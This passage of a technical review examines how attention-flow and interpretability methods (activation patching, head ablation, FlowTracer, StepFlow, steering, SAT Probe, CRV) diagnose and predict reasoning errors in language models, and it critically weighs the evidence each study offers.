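One success is an easy standard to meet, because a trace of 150 tokens has about 2,400 combinations of token and layer to try. The share of patches that succeed is more informative. When the original trace was wrong, the median share was 8 percent. A randomly chosen right trace has a higher share than a randomly chosen wrong one 82 percent of the time. However, the right and wrong traces came from different questions, and patches would probably succeed less often on hard questions whatever the trace contained.

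Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance would produce the right answer. They replaced the copied state in each of about 65,000 successful patches with a random one of the same size. Only 20.7 percent still gave the right answer, so the content of the state matters.

They conclude that the states contain information that solves the problem. Another possibility is that many patches simply get the model to reason again, this time with the question still in front of it. Several results point that way:

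- Patched runs that wrote out full reasoning were right 62.5 percent of the time, and those that gave a bare answer were right 10.8 percent of the time.
- Patches from the first quarter of the trace worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6 against 22.0 percent), although the model has worked out less of the solution at that point.
- With enough room to write, a single early position and layer recovered 80 percent of the questions, close to the model's ordinary accuracy with reasoning.

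One example resembles the baker problem. Imma feeds each of her three cats 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. In the reasoning run, the model left out the number of cats and got six days. The researchers copied the state at the word "need", near the start of that failed trace, into the direct-answer run. The model then wrote a short solution that included all three cats and got the correct answer of two days.

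So the model had the premise available but failed to use it on one run. That fits a failure in information flow. But the experiment never changes attention inside the failed trace, so it can't show that weak flow from "3 cats" caused the mistake.

### Heads that promote errors

A wrong answer can also come from too much influence in the wrong place. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that repeat the same simple operation many times, such as multiplying long numbers. Errors concentrated at a few kinds of token. In a puzzle that required tracking 50 actions, 78.6 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name.

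At the tokens where such errors occurred, they removed one attention head at a time by setting its output to zero. Removing any one of four heads, out of 784, raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. Apart from a few basic heads that the model needed for both, almost none of the heads that supported wrong predictions also supported right ones. In fresh samples from two tasks, removing a single error-promoting head corrected many wrong predictions and left most of the right ones intact.

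The researchers turned this into a repair method. When the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, a small second model picks three attention heads from a short list, and the method removes each in turn and takes a majority vote of the results. Across seven tasks, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.7 to 48.5 percent. When the researchers supplied the exact error locations, accuracy reached 61.3 percent. Without those locations, the method improved the stronger Qwen3-8B by only 1.6 points.

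Changing a doubtful token might help no matter which head is removed, so the method has to be compared with controls. Removing randomly chosen heads worked less well than removing the selected ones on all three tasks where Li and colleagues tried it. Forbidding the model's original token and drawing another helped slightly on one task and made results considerably worse on two. The selected heads therefore seem to contribute to the errors.

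Removing those heads deletes everything they write, so the result still can't distinguish a fault in their attention weights from a fault in what they do with the information. Three of the four heads are in the first layer, where removal affects almost everything that follows. A layer-averaged flow score would probably miss such heads, since it averages them with hundreds of others and usually discards the sign of their influence.

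### Masking the tokens that carry the most flow

If a flow score measures real influence, disturbing the tokens with the highest scores should change the answer most. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* using FlowTracer, which follows paths through the attention weights from the question to the answer. Unlike attention rollout, FlowTracer discards paths that don't reach the answer.

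For each token $j$, FlowTracer computes how much of its influence eventually reaches the answer:

$$h(j) = \sum_{i>j} A_{ij}\,h(i),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the averaged attention that a later token $i$ gives to $j$, and $h = 1$ at an artificial endpoint attached to the answer. It then sends the share $A_{ij}\,h(i)/h(j)$ of token $j$'s flow on to token $i$. Suppose "8" and "Wait" each give "48" an attention weight of 0.5, and that $h$ is 0.4 for "8" but only 0.1 for "Wait". Then $h$ for "48" is 0.25, and 80 percent of its flow goes to "8". A token's total flow measures how much of the traffic from question to answer passes through it.

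Dong and colleagues applied this to GSM8K answers from Qwen3-4B-Base. They masked the attention of 20 percent of the tokens, so information couldn't pass on from them, then had the model generate again.

| Tokens masked | Answer changed | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

One would expect this ordering if the score measured influence. But the high-flow tokens are mostly punctuation, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names, while nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Masking much of the punctuation could disrupt almost any text. A fairer comparison would mask high-flow and low-flow punctuation separately.

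The gap between the two columns consists of answers that changed without switching between right and wrong, so they must have gone from one wrong answer to another. In the high-flow condition, these made up 31 percent of all answers. Wrong answers seem easy to change, and any study that compares how often an intervention changes right and wrong answers needs to allow for this.

FlowTracer's main use is in training. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) gave extra weight to high-flow tokens, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 43.4 percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.4 percent under the standard method. In the 4-billion-parameter model, giving the extra weight only to punctuation and similar tokens kept about three quarters of the gain. These results suggest that the score is useful, but they don't show why a particular answer is wrong. Dong and colleagues say that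 they don't claim attention fully explains reasoning.

### How StepFlow repairs a run

StepFlow tests the diagnosis from Xu and colleagues more directly than these methods do. The team designed one component to counter Shallow Lock-in, where shallow layers neglect the question and early steps, and the other to counter Deep Decay, where the link to the reasoning trace fades in deep layers.

The shallow component, Odds-Equal Bridge, works in the lowest quarter of the layers. While the model writes its trace, it sets a minimum share of attention for the question:

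$$\tau = \min\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{|q|}{|q|+|r|}},\; 0.15\right),$$

where $|q|$ is the length of the question and $|r|$ the length of the trace so far. If a head gives the question less than this, the method raises the question's share to $\tau$ and takes the difference from the trace. For example, a head might give 4 percent of its attention to the question, 86 percent to the trace and 10 percent to everything else. With a minimum of 15 percent, every weight on the question becomes 3.75 times as large, and the trace's share falls to 75 percent. While the model writes its final summary, the trace takes the place of the question and receives the protected share.

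The deep component, Step Momentum Injection, works in the highest quarter of the layers. When a step of the trace ends, it averages the step's value states, which hold the content that attention heads can draw from each token. It then adds a small multiple of the average to the state of the next step's first token:

$$h' = h + 0.06\;\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{k \in a} v_k.$$

Here $a$ is the step that has just ended, and $v_k$ is the value state of its token $k$. The next step therefore starts with a faint summary of step $a$, whether or not any head attends to $a$.

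Xu and colleagues tested StepFlow on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, using five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy rose in all 36 comparisons, by an average of 5.4 points. The largest gain was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B on AIME 2025, from 54.9 to 66.7 percent. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so this gain amounts to about three and a half more problems solved. The same model gained 1.9 points on AIME 2024.

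Extra computation explains only a small part of the gains. With StepFlow, each token takes roughly a third longer to generate. When the researchers spent the same extra time on longer reasoning instead, the 32B model's average over the two competitions rose from 63.8 to 65.0 percent. StepFlow raised it to 70.6 percent.

### Does the repair confirm the diagnosis?

StepFlow could help without correcting the fault that caused the errors. For example, if attention were spread evenly after a 4,000-token trace, a 100-token question would receive only 2.4 percent of it, whether the run was right or wrong. StepFlow would raise that share to 15 percent. The extra attention to the question might help a model even if its errors came from poor arithmetic or a bad plan.

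An intervention can raise accuracy without showing why the model was failing. As a comparison for StepFlow, Xu and colleagues added one sentence to the 7-billion-parameter model's prompt: "Wait, maybe using Python here is a good idea." Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 39.2 to 43.3 percent, almost as high as the 43.8 percent reached with StepFlow, even though the model couldn't run Python. This gain doesn't show that a lack of Python had caused the model's wrong answers.

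Xu and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that StepFlow's effects are specific. If it merely helped the model in some general way, they reason, it shouldn't matter much where or how they applied it. They cite three findings: the two components improve results on different benchmarks, the method works best in the layers where the patterns appear, and it mostly corrects errors in carrying information forward.

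The evidence that the components help different benchmarks is thin. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort:

| Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No StepFlow | 62.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| Shallow component only | 64.5% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Deep component only | 64.0% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Both | 69.2% | 70.3% | 79.5% |

Using both components is clearly better than using one. But the two components differ by only half a point on every benchmark, and the 95 percent interval for the baseline on AIME 2025 runs from 58 to 66 percent, so the data don't show that the components have different strengths.

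The evidence on layers is a little better. In the 32B model, StepFlow scored 66.7 percent on AIME 2025 when each component covered a quarter of the layers, 64.0 percent with a third and 62.3 percent with half. The other two models followed the same pattern. So a narrow intervention works better than a broad one, but every version included the lowest and highest layers. Xu and colleagues didn't try the middle layers alone or swap the positions of the shallow and deep components. If either change worked just as well, the location of the two patterns would have little to do with the gains.

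The count of error types includes only the problems that StepFlow corrected. Without knowing how common each type was among all the errors, we can't tell whether the method corrects some types more reliably than others.

A robustness test in the appendix is better evidence for specificity than any of these. To see whether StepFlow needs accurate step boundaries, Xu and colleagues moved the boundaries to random positions and measured accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

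| Model | No StepFlow | Random boundaries | Correct boundaries | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 62.1% | 62.5% | 64.5% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.2% | 66.8% | 70.3% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% | 59.5% | 63.3% | 27% |

Most of the gain disappears. The paper's text states that accuracy falls by at most 2.0 points, but that is true only of the 32B DeepSeek model. The paper's table shows losses of 3.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 3.8 for QwQ-32B.

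Xu and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness because accuracy stays above the baseline, but the drop supports their case more. With random boundaries, GPT-OSS-20B scores almost the same as it does with the shallow component alone (66.8 against 66.7 percent). The shallow component needs only the division into question, trace and summary, so misplaced step boundaries should mainly affect the deep component. Adding a summary of recent text at arbitrary points seems to add almost nothing to accuracy, which is evidence against a generic benefit. It doesn't establish that Deep Decay was the problem, though, because adding material in the middle of a sentence may be disruptive, while a reminder at the start of a step could help any model.

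The method also matches the diagnosis less closely than its purpose suggests. Deep Decay mainly concerns the final summary, but the deep component acts only between steps of the trace. While the model writes its trace, the shallow component protects only attention to the question. Xu and colleagues credit the shallow component with correcting a run that had dropped the term $36\sin\theta$, which the model had derived a few lines earlier. But as defined in their appendix, this component would have slightly reduced attention to those lines. Chance may also have contributed to the correction, since the model samples its tokens and a small disturbance can change the rest of its output. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a causal link is only suggestive.

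### Steering the answer towards orderly reading

Chen and colleagues, who found that correct answers usually draw on the trace in order, also tried to produce that pattern. They collected correct answers with high scores for orderly reading and wrong answers with low scores. At a chosen layer, they averaged the model's internal states in each group and subtracted the wrong group's average from the correct group's. Adding this difference to the model's states as it writes, a technique called activation steering, should push it towards correct, orderly answers.

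The largest accuracy gain on the three main benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH500 and SVAMP, was 2.6 points, when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 85.8 to 88.4 percent on GSM8K. Ordinary steering, which contrasts right and wrong answers without regard to how they draw on the trace, reached 87.5 percent, so the reading scores account for only 0.9 points, or about 12 of the 1,319 questions. On 60 harder AIME problems, the same model solved four more than before, and a simpler form of ordinary steering accounts for two of those.

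Even the additional gain is hard to attribute to reading order. The two groups still differ in whether the answer is right, so the steering vector can pick up anything else that correlates with correctness, such as shorter traces or greater confidence. Average confidence rose from 82.8 to 84.1 percent in the one test that measured it. The method also steers the model while it writes the trace, so the trace may improve before the answer begins. Holding the trace fixed and steering only the answer would be a cleaner test of whether orderly reading produces better answers.

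### Producing the failure on purpose

If weak flow from the question causes errors, weakening that flow in a run that would otherwise succeed should produce them. Attention knockout is a similar test, but it blocks a route completely. The naturally occurring differences between correct and incorrect answers are much smaller, such as the 6 percent gap in attention to the question that Hao and colleagues found. A model may well fail when it can't attend to the question at all, yet be unaffected by so small a reduction.

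A better test would lower attention in right runs only to the level in wrong runs on the same question. If accuracy hardly fell, the weak flow would probably be a by-product of the failure. The reverse test would raise attention to the normal level just before the error in wrong runs, and compare the effect with that of an equal increase in attention to another part of the question.

In the baker problem, that means boosting "Twelve of them burn" in one set of runs and "sells each bag for 4 dollars" in another, shortly before the model writes its first operation. If missing information about the burnt rolls caused the error, only the first boost should make the model more likely to write 60 − 12. If both boosts helped equally, the model would be benefiting from extra attention to the question in general.

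## What kinds of reasoning failure can the patterns reveal?

Flow patterns may reveal that a model failed to use a fact it had read or a result it had worked out, but they can't show that the fact or result was false. Researchers have mostly measured flow across all wrong answers together rather than by type of error, so most proposed matches between failures and patterns remain untested.

The baker problem could fail in at least five ways:

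| Failure | In the baker problem | Pattern said to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten premise | Ignores the burnt rolls and divides 60 by 6 | Little flow from the question in shallow layers |
| Result not carried forward | Works out 48 rolls, then divides 60 by 6 | Little flow from earlier steps |
| Sound trace, wrong answer | Reaches 32 in the trace but answers 40 | Attention from the answer scattered over the trace |
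| First step crowds out the second | Answers 8, the number of bags | Strong late influence from the intermediate result |
| Conceptual error | Adds 4 to 8 instead of multiplying | None, because the flow looks normal |

### Forgotten premises and lost results

Xu and colleagues collected cases from AIME 2024 and 2025 in which a model failed without StepFlow and succeeded with it, then sorted them by hand to find out which errors StepFlow repairs.

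| Type of error | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic result not carried forward | 38% | 30% |
| Forgotten premise | 34% | 42% |
| Skipped step | 18% | 14% |
| Conceptual error | 10% | 14% |

The first two types add up to 72 percent in both models. Xu and colleagues classify both as failures to pass information from one step to another.

The paper doesn't make clear how many cases these percentages describe. It gives the number 60, but the two contests have only 60 problems between them, and each model solves about 38 of those in a typical run without StepFlow. The percentages don't fit 60 cases either, since 20 out of 60 is 33 percent and 21 is 35 percent. With ordinary rounding, 50 is the smallest number of cases that produces all four figures for the 32B model, and it also fits GPT-OSS-20B exactly. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem, so they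 may have sorted 50 answers per model instead of 60 problems. In that case, the 72 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 points, or more if several answers came from the same problem.

Xu and colleagues also write that StepFlow corrects these information-passing errors at five to seven times the rate of conceptual errors, but that figure compares only the two types' shares of the corrected cases.

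The paper doesn't report flow scores for each error type, so the taxonomy doesn't show which pattern accompanies which error. Shallow Lock-in is also too broad to separate the two largest error types, because it combines a weak link to the question with a weak link to early steps. *Focus on Your Question!* comes closer to matching patterns with errors in its study of rationale drift, because it measured flow on errors already sorted by hand.

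Errors are hard to sort by type because a single run can contain more than one. In the run that dropped the term 36 sin θ, that mistake leads to about 569, but the model flagged the number as suspicious and, after further reasoning, answered 593. It must have made another error after losing the term, which a single label for the whole run would hide.

Another example, about the temperatures of two planets, fits two labels. The shortened trace ends with $(2/3.5)^{1/3}$, which is correct and equals 0.83, but the model chose the option 0.69, which is $(2/3.5)^{2/3}$. Xu and colleagues conclude that it lost an exponent during the calculation. Judging by the printed trace, it could equally be a sound trace followed by a wrong answer. (The option letters are unreliable too. The paper marks B, printed as 0.75, as correct, although 0.83 is option C.)

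### When the answer departs from a sound trace

Chen and colleagues illustrate this failure with the problem about Gage's cubes, in which the model settled on 35 in its trace but gave 22 as its final answer. They attribute the error to disorganised attention over a long, cluttered trace.

The text of the answer suggests a more specific explanation, which is that the model solved the problem again using an interpretation it had just rejected. By the end of the trace, it had decided that Gage owned 10 red and 12 blue cubes before receiving any more. The answer restates the problem with those numbers as his total after the gift, which gives 22. The last sentence of the trace mentions both totals, so close attention to it wouldn't have guaranteed the right answer.

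Such cases are rare in Chen and colleagues' data, and a further test suggests that most of the errors they could correct arose in the reasoning trace, before the model wrote its answer. Steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B only while it wrote its answer raised accuracy on GSM8K from 85.8 to 86.6 percent. Steering it during the trace as well raised accuracy to 88.1 percent.

Mismatches between the reasoning trace and the final answer are more common in models that reason about images. *CORA* (2026) found that when the two disagreed, the final answer was right more often than the answer the trace implied, so a weak link between them isn't necessarily a fault.

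Sometimes a model computes a result but doesn't give it in its answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) sorted 697 wrong traces from a counting task. In 55 of them, the model left its number in the reasoning or lost it to formatting. A researcher who counted these as reasoning failures would be looking for a flow pattern that may not exist.

### An intermediate answer that wins

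Strong flow from a correct intermediate result can also accompany an error. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied two-step, or two-hop, questions such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model has to complete the sentence without first writing out any reasoning. The right answer is Leopold, but a model that stops after the first hop will answer Maria, Mozart's mother.

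Llama-2 7B correctly answered 52.3 percent of 568 such questions about people. It gave the first-hop answer to 42.4 percent. For the remaining 5.3 percent, it ignored the first hop and applied the second directly to the person named in the question, which in the Mozart example would mean naming his own wife.

To trace these errors, Yu and colleagues developed a method called logit flow. It breaks down what each attention head and feed-forward block adds to the state into small pieces, which they call neurons. If $h$ is the state entering a layer and $v$ is one neuron's contribution, the neuron's importance for the predicted word $s$ is

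$$\log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h).$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model would give the word if it converted that state directly into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers. This identifies neurons that promote the word directly, most of which are in late layers. The researchers then took the 300 most important attention neurons, measured how strongly each earlier feed-forward neuron activated them, and summed the results by layer and position.

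The position of the first relation ("mother") had much more influence when the model gave the first-hop answer than when it answered correctly. Activation patching and tests on two newer models gave the same result. The table shows the importance of that position.

| Model | Logit flow: right | Logit flow: wrong | Patching: right | Patching: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Chart only | Chart only | 1.7% | 5.4% |
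| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 32.2% | 5.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% | 40.4% | 11.2% | 21.5% |

Yu and colleagues explain the errors by timing. The late layers at "mother" already hold the answer "Maria". In the wrong runs, this information reaches the last position at about layer 28. The model's knowledge of who Maria's husband was is spread over roughly layers 20 to 31, so only the last few layers can still use the information. It makes Leopold somewhat more likely, but raises the probability of Maria even more.

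A score averaged across layers could make these failures look like sound reasoning, because the model does use the right intermediate result, but only in layers that come too late.

Part of the gap may arise because logit flow measures influence on the word the model predicted, which is "Leopold" in a right run and "Maria" in a wrong one. A position that already holds "Maria" will do more to produce "Maria". A fairer comparison would measure how that position affects the difference between the scores for "Leopold" and "Maria" in both right and wrong runs.

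Their repair, back attention, lets an early layer use what the late layers computed, so the second hop can start with enough layers left. It raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions from 11.5 to 47.8 percent. However, they trained the added component and compared the result with a model that had no extra training, so better timing may explain only part of the gain. A fairer test used small models trained from scratch to add numbers. A one-layer model scored 83.8 percent without back attention and 93.8 percent with it, while an ordinary two-layer model scored 92.5 percent.

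Writing out the first hop should also reduce the timing problem, because the word "Maria" then enters the network again at the first layer. The pattern may therefore be less common in models that write a reasoning trace.

### False premises with healthy flow

Xu and colleagues describe two problems that StepFlow didn't correct. One is the geometry problem in which the model considered only rhombuses aligned with the axes and reasoned consistently from that special case. They call the saliency patterns healthy but give no scores for this run.

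In the second, from AIME 2025, the model dropped an absolute value in its third step and based the next three steps on the resulting constraint. StepFlow made matters slightly worse by helping the model preserve the wrong result.

As these cases show, flow measures whether a model used information, and its formulas don't depend on whether that information was true. If the baker's trace contains "60 − 12 = 46" and the model uses 46 in the next step, the flow between the two steps can be just as strong as it would be for the correct value, 48.

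Language models often seem to make an error and then reason consistently from it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied competition mathematics traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model. Gemini 3 Pro marked the segments that introduced an error and prevented a correct answer, and people checked its work. More than 85 percent of the failures began in the first 30 percent of the trace. After the error, the reasoning typically stayed plausible and consistent with it.

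In 43.5 percent of the wrong traces, only one segment was invalid. A flow score averaged over such a trace mostly measures steps that introduced no error. If the trace has 50 steps of equal weight, the faulty step contributes 2 percent of the average.

A wrong reasoning trace can also precede a right answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models corrupted traces and found that they could still produce right final answers, especially the larger models. This happened even with the question removed and the corrupted trace as the only context, so the models must have used the trace to reach the answer.

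### Can one pattern come from several failures?

Scattered attention can come from at least two kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues found it in the cube problem, where the trace reached the right result, and in ordinary wrong answers, which usually follow a mistaken trace. Their examples of ordinary wrong answers are to a question about when a lemon tree becomes profitable and another about compound interest. In all three cases, the attention centroid hardly moved forward. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether the mistake happened in the trace or afterwards.

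One attention head can also contribute to several kinds of error. In their study of long, repetitive tasks, Li and colleagues chose eight to ten heads per model that together covered all the main error types in five tasks, and each head was involved in more than one type. A small model trained to pick the right head to remove in Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 80 percent of the time on familiar tasks and 53 percent on two new ones, so some of the overlap extends beyond the original tasks.

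Conversely, a single kind of mistake can have several internal causes. When the model divides 60 by six, its attention heads may not have attended to the burnt rolls at all, or they may have attended to the wrong number. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that models make errors because their attention is imprecise when a task contains many similar tokens. Attention to "60" instead of "12" still counts as flow from the question, so a score for the whole segment would hardly change.

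The right information may also arrive but receive less support than a wrong alternative. Li and colleagues examined two heads that promote particular next words in Qwen2.5-7B, at points where the model made an error. Among the words these heads promoted, the wrong one had an average rank of 2.5 and the right one 4.3, so the right word was still available but had slightly less support.

### Which labelled errors would help?

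Labels that describe only the content of a mistake don't explain how the model made it. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, separates misunderstandings of the problem from logical errors, with several classes of each. But a model can misunderstand a sentence either by barely attending to it or by attending closely and interpreting it wrongly.

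More useful labels record what each step depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) identifies the premises of every step and distinguishes native errors, which are mistakes in the step itself, from accumulation errors, which are valid steps based on a false premise. In the absolute-value problem, step three would be a native error and the next three steps would be accumulation errors.

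If flow measures whether a step uses its premises, not whether they are true, accumulation errors should have the same flow as correct steps. Native errors should also be labeled by whether the step left out a premise it needed, because only those that did should show weak flow from that premise. Labelers shouldn't see the flow scores, or they may find the errors they expect.

Researchers also have to decide where a failure begins. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, had two Qwen3 models continue wrong traces from many points, usually 8 or 16 times from each. They looked for the step after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. This step typically came late in the trace, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that most errors began early. The studies used different models and problems, but both results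 could be right, because a model can make a mistake early and still be able to correct it many steps later.

Subhnil and colleagues also show that an apparent signature of a failure type can easily mislead. They trained two probes, small networks that predict success from a model's internal states, on the same layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They compared traces that became unrecoverable partway through with near misses, which could still have succeeded from any point tested. One probe gave the unrecoverable trace the higher score 76 percent of the time, and the other only 40 percent. The probes differed in their training labels and several other design choices, so the ranking depended on the probe's design as well as the type of failure.

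The best natural examples may be failures that the model could still have avoided just before the error. Comparing right and wrong continuations from that point holds the question and all the earlier text constant. In more than 20 percent of the failed traces that Zhu and colleagues studied, at least one new continuation from the last valid step reached the right answer.

A planned test needs 63 conceptual errors to detect a gap of half a standard deviation. If 10 percent of errors are conceptual, someone would have to label about 630 errors to find that many.

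Editing correct traces would take less work than relying only on natural errors. A researcher could change 48 to 46 in the baker's trace, let the model continue, and measure whether the flow from that step changes. Deleting the step would imitate a lost result. Edited mistakes may differ from those a model makes by itself, so researchers would still need to check the results on a smaller set of natural errors.

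## Can flow patterns predict errors on new questions?

Detectors built on attention, or on wider maps of a model's computation, often reach an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.9 on the kinds of question they were trained on. They usually do worse on other kinds. Few studies have checked whether counting tokens would predict errors just as well.

### Why a clear gap can predict poorly

Suppose the flow scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions whose means are half a standard deviation apart. With 500 answers in each group, that gap is about eight standard errors wide, so it is almost certainly real. But now draw one right and one wrong answer at random. The difference between their scores averages 0.5 standard deviations and itself has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The right answer therefore has the higher score with probability

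$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.354) \approx 0.64,$$

where $d$ is the gap in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Real data can come close to this. In the lowest layers, Hao and colleagues found a gap of 0.48 in attention to the question, with an AUROC of 0.63. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a gap of about 1.8.

Prediction is harder still when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a detector with $d = 0.5$ flags every answer on the wrong-answer side of the midpoint between the two means. It catches 60 of the 100 wrong answers but also flags about 360 right ones, so only one in seven flagged answers is wrong.

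### Attention to the key words of a question

One of the first attention-based detectors dealt with factual recall. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters more than 40,000 prompts, such as a request for a basketball player's birth year. They call the player's name a constraint because the answer has to fit it.

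Their detector, SAT Probe, measures attention from the last token before the answer to the constraint. For each head, it takes the largest weight on any token of the constraint. A logistic regression then combines these weights:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell h}\,A^{(\ell,h)} + b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The coefficients $w_{\ell h}$ and $b$ come from training on labelled answers, so the probe can rely on a few informative heads instead of averaging all of them.

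The table gives the average AUROC over the seven datasets whose questions have one constraint. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its answer.

| Model | Confidence | SAT Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

SAT Probe's small lead over confidence comes from two datasets, about people's citizenship and mother tongue. Confidence did better in 14 of the 21 pairings of model and dataset. But combining the two signals did better on average than using either alone, so attention adds information beyond confidence.

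Part of what the probe adds may be information about how famous the person is. The attention weights predicted a player's popularity with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, and popularity alone predicted correct answers about players with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. The probe is still just as useful for warning of errors, but low attention doesn't clearly show why an answer is wrong, since the model may know too little about an obscure player.

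Yuksekgonul and colleagues report no length-only baseline, but length can explain little of the probe's performance because the probe runs before the model writes its answer, and questions in the same dataset differ only in the name they contain. In the two smaller models, the probe did about as well using only the first half of the layers, so a system could abandon a doubtful answer before finishing the computation.

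A single probe trained on a mixture of all seven datasets averaged 0.80 for the 7B model, close to the average for separate probes. For the 70B model, using a single probe instead of separate ones lowered the average from 0.80 to 0.74. Neither figure measures transfer to an unfamiliar kind of question, because the training mixture included every kind in the test.

SAT Probe can also show which requirement in a question the model failed to meet. For prompts asking for a book by a given author from a given period, it predicted errors about the author with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.87 and errors about the period with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. A confidence score is a single number for the whole answer. A similar probe for the baker problem would score "Twelve of them burn" separately from the price of a bag.

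### How widely attention spreads

*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* tests a detector that needs no training, on reasoning as well as recall. For token $i$ and one head, its score is

$$1 - \sum_j a_{ij}^2.$$

This quantity is zero when all the attention goes to one token and approaches 1 as the attention spreads over many. It also measures how easily a small change in the head's inputs would shift its attention. The idea is that training settles the attention patterns behind familiar associations, so an answer that depends on unsettled patterns is more likely to be wrong. As a small model learned the answers to trivia questions during training, its scores on those questions did fall, but only by 0.0035 on average.

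The detector averages the score over tokens and heads. Across five datasets and five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, its mean AUROC was 0.736. The best competing method that needed no training, an earlier attention-based score, reached 0.685. The table compares the detector with token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, and with the confidence the model states in words.

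| Model | Writes a reasoning trace? | Attention spread | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Yes | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The detector beats confidence in four of the five models, but length could explain much of its success. If a head attends evenly to $n$ tokens, its score is $1 - 1/n$, which rises with every token the model writes. The paper doesn't test length alone as a baseline, and its results look much like what length would produce. The detector works well in the Qwen3 models, which write traces, but barely works in Llama, which writes none. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the detector's AUROC is 0.879. Using length alone on a subset of the same problems, Althoubi obtained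 AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929, though with other models.

Truncated answers may also have made errors easier to predict. The researchers capped outputs at 768 tokens and removed truncated answers only from the training data, so unfinished answers may have counted as wrong in the tests.

The researchers also trained a logistic regression on the separate scores of all the heads. On questions from the dataset it was trained on, its AUROC averaged 0.867. On other datasets it fell to about 0.74, no better than the untrained average. A similar classifier trained on the model's hidden states started equally high, at 0.868, and according to the appendix fell further, to 0.62. (The main text gives 0.739 for that transferred classifier, which may really be the result for attention.)

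### Graphs of the model's computation

A score for a whole answer can't show which step went wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, judge each step separately with a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV. It has four stages:

1. Replace every feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the block using a small number of active features. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.
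2. For each reasoning step, trace which tokens and features influenced the model's prediction, and how strongly. The result is an attribution graph.
3. Summarise the graph in a list of numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they connect.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is right.

The researchers tested CRV on true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of training and test data. It also shows the best competing method, which in all three cases used the model's output scores.

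| Tested on | Best competitor | CRV trained on logic | CRV trained on arithmetic | CRV trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

CRV wins clearly when the training and test data match, but loses in five of the six other cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different domains leave different signatures. The poor transfer from arithmetic to GSM8K is surprising because GSM8K's word problems also involve arithmetic. Differences in wording and layout may contribute, since the graph includes the text the model has read.

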